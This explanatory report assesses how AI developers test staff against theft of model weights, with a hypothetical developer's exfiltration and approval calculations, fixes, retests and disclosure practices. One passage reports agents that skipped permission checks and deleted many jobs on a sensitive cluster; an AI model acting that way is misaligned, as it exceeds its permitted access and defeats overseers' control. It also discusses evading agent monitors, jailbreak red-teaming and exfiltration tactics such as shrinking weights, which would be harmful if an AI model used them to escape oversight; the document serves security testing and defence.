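Larkfield's test plan requires the analyst to stop the transfer before 1% of the file leaves. At the fastest rate, hardly anyone could do this. At the slowest, the analyst has more than four hours to notice an alert, investigate it and act. The table also shows how a rate limit and token expiry support each other. If the transfer stops when a stolen token expires after an hour, the attacker gets almost a quarter of the file at 1 gigabit per second, but almost nothing at 10 megabits per second.

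The limit has to apply to all connections combined, because an attacker could otherwise open ten connections at 10 megabits per second each and finish in under two days. An attacker could also shrink the file first by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. This would reduce two terabytes to half a terabyte and the transfer time from 18.5 days to 4.6, with some loss of model quality. Copying the weights to another customer's storage at the same cloud provider might avoid the capped connection. Anthropic has a separate control that blocks attempts to write weights to storage outside its protected systems.

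A developer can't set the lowest possible limit on outbound data, because legitimate work also moves data. In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it expected to reach rates that would make undetected theft very difficult. It also said setting the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

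### What a second approver adds

To decide which weakness to fix first, Larkfield can estimate an attacker's chance of success at each step, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. These figures are illustrative:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The help desk registers a new key for the caller | 20% |
| The attacker gets an approved laptop | 50% |
| The approver grants the request for weights | 10% |
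| The attacker copies the whole file before anyone stops the transfer | 30% |

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%

Now suppose Larkfield requires a second approver, who also grants such requests 10% of the time. If the two decide independently, the chance falls from 0.3% to 0.03%. But both approvers see the same convincing story about an urgent safety test. If the second approver believes it in 60% of the cases where the first does, the chance is 0.3% × 0.60 = 0.18%, only 40% lower than with one approver.

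| Arrangement | Outsider who starts with the help desk | Recruited engineer with access |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.30% | 3.0% |
| Two approvers who decide independently | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Two approvers who may believe the same pretext | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| One approver, and the help desk registers only 2% of false keys | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Fixing the help desk doesn't help against a recruited engineer, because the engineer skips the first two steps. Against the outsider, the fix works as well as an ideal second approver and doesn't slow down any request for weights.

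A second approver is more useful if the two check different things. The first could check whether the task needs the weights, and the second could phone the requester's manager without knowing what the first decided. Testers can send the same flawed requests to pairs of approvers and measure how often both are fooled, although with eight approvers the estimate will be rough.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 5.8% with one approver, 3.5% with two who may believe the same pretext, and 0.6% with two who decide independently. These percentages are guesses, so they are mainly useful for comparing fixes. If a fix looks best under only one set of guesses, Larkfield should retest the step it addresses before spending money on it.

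### From a finding to a fix that works

| Finding | Control | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve an outside application on a fake page | Block applications that the security team has not approved | Use the same request in a new lure, and check that pressing the button gives no access |
| The help desk registers a key for a caller who fails the checks | The software requires the manager's confirmation through the staff directory | Repeat the call with another agent, then try to change the manager's number first |
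| An employee opens a malicious file | Software allowlisting | Send the same type of file, then a script that an approved program can run |
| A copied token works from the tester's laptop | Hourly login and network source rules | Use a new token from outside the network, then from an employee's laptop |
| An approver grants a request for a closed project | The request form looks up the project and rejects closed ones | Cite the closed project again, then an open but unrelated one |
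| An insider copies the stand-in file for 12 days unnoticed | A lower egress limit and an alert on the total amount sent | Copy at the same speed, then more slowly |
| Nobody finds a hidden recorder | Regular searches of meeting rooms | Hide another one in a different room |

Each fix needs one owner with the authority to make it. The help-desk manager can retrain agents but probably can't alter the login software, so assigning the key-registration problem to that manager would produce more training rather than a software fix. For any finding that helps an attacker reach the weights, Larkfield could require a temporary measure within a day, a permanent fix within 30 days and a retest two weeks later. The temporary measure for key registration might be to have a supervisor register every new key.

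Some people or machines will need an exception, such as an engineer whose essential tool doesn't work with allowlisting. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Every exception should have a reason, an owner and an expiry date. Testers should see the list of exceptions, because an attacker who discovers one will use it. In the earlier example, exempting one of the 40 people from the device check would raise an outsider's chance of success through that person's account from 0.3% to 0.6%.

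A fix is unproven until someone repeats the attack that exposed the problem. A new setting may cover only some laptops, or agents may have found a way around a confirmation step. The testers or controllers should decide when a finding is closed, because the owner has an interest in calling it fixed.

The retest should first repeat the original attack as closely as possible, then vary it. If testers change the pretext, the caller and the time of day all at once, staff may refuse only because the new story is less convincing. Testers still need the variations, since staff may refuse a repeated attack only because they recognise it.

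A technical fix is much easier to verify than training. If the software now blocks unconfirmed keys, testers can confirm this with a few attempts through each route. If Larkfield has only retrained its agents, testers need to make many more calls. A help desk that still gave in to one caller in five would refuse 14 calls in a row about 4% of the time, so testers would need about 14 straight refusals to be reasonably confident that it had improved at all. Retests should also continue after a fix first passes, since a software update or a new supplier can undo it.

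### The cost to research

Every check takes staff time. Suppose Larkfield's 40 staff with access each make three requests for weights a week, and each request takes an approver five minutes. A second approver would add ten hours of work a week and double the average load on the eight approvers from 15 requests to 30. If each request also took half an hour longer, researchers would wait another 60 hours a week in total, although they could do other work in the meantime. Busier approvers might also check less carefully, which would reduce the benefit of having two.

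Developers can avoid most of this extra work if few tasks need a full copy of the weights. If only ten of the 120 weekly requests need one, requiring a second approver for just those ten adds 50 minutes of work a week. The other requests can go through a restricted interface.

Anthropic said in 2025 that its stricter reviews of code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, but it published no measurements with this claim. It used its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Larkfield can measure any slowdown by recording how long researchers wait for access before and after it changes a control. It should also watch for workarounds, such as staff keeping a permission open all week or moving weights somewhere more convenient, because these may leave the weights less secure than before.

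### The case against punishing people who fail

The best evidence that consequences for failing tests help comes from Lain and colleagues' study, in which a warning email was followed by fewer repeated failures. But the threat was only a training course, and the training page worked about as well without a threat. The researchers found no significant benefit from the course itself for people who failed a second time and had to take it. Ho and colleagues describe a similar result at a US healthcare system, where people who had failed at least five tests continued to fail more often than their colleagues after mandatory training.

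In Hydari and colleagues' study of a university, the security team wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking phishing links. Because most repeated clicking reflected lasting differences between people, the researchers suggested that repeat clickers may instead need better technical protection or a different way of working. The university imposed no penalties, so the study can't show whether they would have helped.

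Penalties would also fall on some people who were merely unlucky. Recruiters and others whose jobs involve handling many messages from strangers would be at greater risk.

The strongest reason not to punish staff is that punishment gives them a motive to hide their mistakes. In *Phishing in Organizations*, few of those who took a dangerous action reported it immediately, even without a penalty. If an engineer approves a malicious application and says nothing because she fears for her bonus, the attacker may keep access for weeks. None of these studies measured how much penalties reduce reporting, but a developer has little to gain from risking that reduction.

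A developer can still act on some failures. If an approver keeps granting flawed requests after the procedure has improved, the developer should give the role to someone else, without cutting the approver's pay or creating a disciplinary record. It should announce this rule before testing starts. Knowingly bypassing a control or lying to investigators is misconduct rather than a failed test, so discipline is appropriate in those cases.

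## Judging a developer's testing from outside

Regulators, auditors, customers and researchers can seldom watch a staff test, so they rely on what the developer publishes or agrees to show them. As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published a click rate, a reporting rate or the result of a social-engineering exercise on its own staff. Outsiders therefore can't compare developers' results, but they can ask what a testing programme covers, who checks it and what changes after a failure.

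### What developers disclose

In May 2025, Anthropic described red-team exercises that simulated attacks to find gaps in its controls. It also used penetration testers, who try to break into systems, and outside auditors, who suggested important improvements to the first design of its ASL-3 controls. Its list of threats included phishing and the coercion of employees. It didn't disclose whether the exercises involved calling or emailing staff, how many people the testers tried to deceive, or how often they succeeded.

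Anthropic did report more than 100 new controls and 5.2% of employees in security or related jobs. These figures measure effort, and a company could match both and still have a help desk that registers new keys for callers without checking who they are.

Certificates have a similar limit. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an outside firm checks whether a company's stated controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. Neither sets a maximum click rate in phishing tests or requires test calls to the help desk. Customers can often read the full SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, and should look for controls that depend on staff and any exceptions the auditor found.

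Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The February 2026 edition lists Anthropic's ten controls on access to weights but gives no results of staff tests. Anthropic withheld some text about two-party control and an entire appendix from it for reasons of public safety. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August edition without identifying the six, so a reader can't tell whether a caveat concerns approvers who grant too many requests or a fault in the network.

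Anthropic has been more precise about how well it monitors its AI agents. In February it reported that an AI system that reviews the agents' actions caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test set and 98% to 100% in two smaller sets. These were early tests on mostly artificial data, but Anthropic reported the number of cases and what counted as success. A developer could report test calls to its help desk in the same way.

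Other developers' published frameworks are no more informative about staff. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists regular third-party audits among its security measures. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Meta's 2025 framework promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claimed in 2025 that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. None of the four developers backed these statements with results from staff tests.

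### "Red-teaming" often means attacking the model

In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it had completed "World-class internal red-teaming". The archived wording in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the goal was to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. These safeguards were classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The goal's title alone could easily suggest that testers had tried to deceive employees or break into offices.

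Anthropic compared an automated jailbreak-finder with people who had competed for rewards between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. This is evidence about how users can misuse a model, and has no bearing on whether an approver would grant a stranger's request for the weights.

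Other familiar words can mislead in the same way:

- **Bug bounty:** This may reward people for finding jailbreaks, software flaws or both. It rarely invites strangers to phone employees.
- **Insider:** Anthropic's roadmap uses the word for AI systems as well as people.
- **Independent review:** In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company promises a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not assess how well those procedures worked.

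To tell whether a test covered staff or only technical systems, an outsider can ask what the testers attacked and whether an employee's decision could have changed the result. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. This was a serious security test of the monitoring system, but it did not test the staff.

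### Anthropic's plan to search internal records

A separate goal in the roadmap does concern employees. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it has central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders".

If Anthropic reached this goal, it would have a monitoring system but would still have to test it with simulated insiders. An outsider should also ask how many honest employees the system flags each month.

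How much activity a developer monitors matters as much as how accurate the monitoring is. An account on ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an employee, whose AI use Anthropic didn't log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the damage. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to the same account, monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. An insider who knew about these gaps could use them to avoid being monitored.

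Anthropic also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. When it says it has met this goal, outsiders should ask which items it left out. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, so an unfinished fix to the help desk could matter more than several finished ones elsewhere.

### What the EU Code and US state laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Code of Practice that explains how to comply is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), whose signatories recognise that they will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art and should keep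 assessing whether their measures work.

A signatory first defines a "Security Goal", which sets out the attackers it intends to withstand. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate protections depend on this goal but include measures against insider threats. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter also covers physical security.

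An appendix to the chapter lists measures including background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, red-teaming, and independent security reviews if the company's own expertise isn't sufficient. It also calls for periodic integrity tests of personnel to check whether the insider-threat measures work, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring tests of staff.

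However, the Code leaves a lot unspecified. An integrity test could be a simulated insider exercise with a volunteer, or a secret offer of a bribe, and a company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The appendix specifies email filters against social engineering. A signatory could install good filters and run an integrity test on a few engineers without ever finding out whether its help desk gives keys to impostors.

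| Rule | What it asks for | Does it require tests of staff? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Vetting, insider-threat training, security reviews, red-teaming | Yes, in general terms, for companies that sign; it doesn't specify phishing simulations or calls |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | No |
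| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar published framework, and faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Apparently not |

California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that promises quarterly tests of its help desk would therefore have a legal reason to run them. But developers also have a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate security testing" is easier to meet.

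Incident reports won't fill this gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. Under that part of the definition, a developer wouldn't have to report a theft that harmed nobody, let alone a test in which a help-desk agent gave a key to a stranger.

If the Illinois auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, they will not examine staff tests unless the framework mentions them. Studies of published policies have a similar limitation. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the Code with the commitments and practices of leading AI companies. Such a comparison can reveal a missing commitment, but outsiders need test records to see whether a company keeps the commitments it has made.

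### What people told Reuters about OpenAI

Current and former employees may know about weaknesses that never appear in a framework. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article republished by NDTV, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board. The concerns began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter. Some staff had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Besides the broad access to code, the five said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a motivated intruder could find crucial information.

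OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and has restricted access to sensitive work. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. The company said it "now" does so, which doesn't contradict their account of the past.

The report is useful evidence, but it has limits. Its sources are anonymous, some of the complaints are years old, and people who lost an internal argument may remember it unfairly. But several people gave similar accounts, and OpenAI confirmed that access had become narrower. The claim that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August comes from only one person.

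Break-ins by outside researchers provide a different check. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said three of its researchers got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have reached Anthropic Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included business contacts and basic account records. It is unclear from these two descriptions how serious the breach was. Neither the OpenAI case nor the Anthropic case shows how staff would respond to a deceptive call.

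An outsider can also examine how a developer learned of past incidents. Someone outside Anthropic told it that contractors had misused an API key, and it discovered its unlogged agents after jobs disappeared. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) adds that Anthropic unintentionally gave AI systems internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation, which it discovered in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. These incidents are too different to yield a detection rate, but a company that often learns of problems by accident or from others should have to show that it would notice a careful insider.

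### What publishing results would tell an attacker

The case for secrecy is strongest when a result would tell attackers something they couldn't safely find out otherwise. Suppose Larkfield published that its analysts took 12 days to notice a slow transfer of the stand-in file. A dishonest engineer could then copy the real weights at a speed that would finish in ten days. Without the published result, the engineer would have had to risk being fired and jailed to learn this by trial and error.

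Secrecy protects much less if attackers can easily repeat the test. If Larkfield's help desk gives in to one caller in five, an attacker can expect to succeed after about five calls. Publishing the rate would save the attacker some effort, but the weakness would be there either way. Once Larkfield has changed the software and confirmed the fix, the old result is of little use to an attacker.

Publishing results for small groups could also expose individuals. If a developer reports that one of eight approvers granted every flawed request, colleagues or a recruiter from a foreign intelligence service could work out who it was. Publication could tempt security teams to send lures that are easier to spot.

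If developers publish nothing, outsiders can't distinguish a developer with excellent results from one with terrible results or one that ran no tests, so customers can't reward good security. If a developer redacts part of a report, outsiders can't tell whether the missing text would reveal weaknesses to attackers or only embarrass the developer.

Delay and aggregation can resolve much of this conflict. A developer can publish what it tested and whether it fixed the problems, while keeping unfixed weaknesses, alarm thresholds and individual results confidential. Larkfield might divide its information like this:

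| Subject | Public report | Confidential audit |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | Two rounds of calls this year; at least one caller got a key; a software fix has passed a retest | Number of calls and failures, notes of each call, skipped checks |
| Approvers | Tests covered every approver; some granted flawed requests; the request form has changed | Every test request and decision, under random identifiers |
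| Insider exercise | One exercise, starting with an engineer's normal access; the controllers had to help once | Route taken, detection time, egress limit |
| Fixes | Nine serious findings; seven fixed and retested; two more than 30 days overdue | What the two overdue findings are, and who is responsible |

The last row may be the most informative for the public because it shows whether the company acts on the problems its tests find. An entry such as "two overdue findings" would barely help an attacker.

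### Confidential audits and other compromises

In a confidential audit, an outsider sees the evidence and publishes a judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did something similar for Anthropic's claims about AI systems that do AI research. METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This criticism shows readers that the reviewer was willing to disagree. A review of staff tests could work the same way, with the lures and call notes as the evidence.

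Anthropic's policy sets useful terms for such reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the whole Risk Report except what the company must legally withhold. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and to judge whether its redactions are reasonable. Yet the policy requires this full review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

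Under the policy, reviewers should also have experience testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Someone with that background may not know whether a help-desk call was realistic or whether a lure was too easy to spot. An audit of staff tests needs someone who has run such exercises, and probably an employment lawyer.

An auditor should repeat some of the work as well as read about it. Suppose a developer claims to have fixed all its findings, but a fifth of the fixes don't work. An auditor who picks ten at random and repeats the original attacks has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that fails:

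1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

With five, the chance is 67%. The auditor must choose which fixes to check, because otherwise the developer could pick the ten it is sure of.

Audits also have weaknesses. A developer that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year, and the auditor's files become another target for thieves. A regulator with access to the results is harder to replace. Financial supervisors already oversee confidential tests of this kind at banks. But a regulator needs staff who understand the tests, and the public still has to trust its judgement.

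Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for publishing a proposal on how governments can support this. Embedded evaluators could watch a help-desk exercise as it happened if their access covered the company's own security and the exercise controllers let them in.

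Employees can also check a developer's claims. Anthropic promises to give the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of them, and to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. An employee who knew that a claimed staff test had never taken place could challenge the claim. This is easier if the public report is specific, because a vague claim like "we test regularly" is hard to contradict. A specific description would also commit Anthropic to reporting noteworthy departures from it, since the company promises to do this for the safeguards its Risk Reports describe.

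### Questions to ask a developer

Good answers can still be false, so an auditor should ask for a document supporting each one, such as the signed scope, the log of a call or the record of a retest. Customers and researchers may get only the answers, but they can still notice when a developer answers a different question from the one they asked.

| Question | A good answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
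| What did the testers attack? | "Help-desk identity checks, approvals of requests for weights, and hiring checks" | "We red-team extensively", followed by examples of jailbreaks |
| Whom did the tests cover? | The number of people who can reach weights or change access, including at suppliers and cloud providers, and how many the tests included | An average for the whole company |
| Which attackers did they imitate? | An industrial spy with four weeks to prepare, and a recruited engineer with normal access | "Sophisticated threats" |
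| Who is outside the threat model? | Named groups, such as administrators with permanent access, and a plan for covering them | "Our security protects against insiders", without a definition |
| How often do tests take place? | Calls every quarter and an insider exercise every year, with the dates of the last ones | "Regularly" |
| What counted as failure? | Limits set before the test, and the number of attempts and failures | A click rate that fell, with no information about the lures |
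| Who noticed, and how soon? | Times for the first report and the response, and any help the controllers gave the testers | "We found no evidence of compromise" |
| What changed afterwards? | A control with an owner and a deadline, and a retest that repeated the attack | Everyone who failed took a course |
| Who checked the results? | An outsider who chose which fixes to test again | The security team, or a certificate that doesn't cover staff tests |
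| What is missing from the public version? | A reason for each omission, and a reviewer's opinion on whether it changes the conclusion | Redactions that nobody outside has seen behind |
| How does the company treat people who fail? | No punishment, few people with access to names, and a way to complain | Managers receive a list of names |
| Can staff dispute the company's account? | An anonymous route to the board, and no contract that stops them from raising safety concerns | Staff may speak only through the press office |
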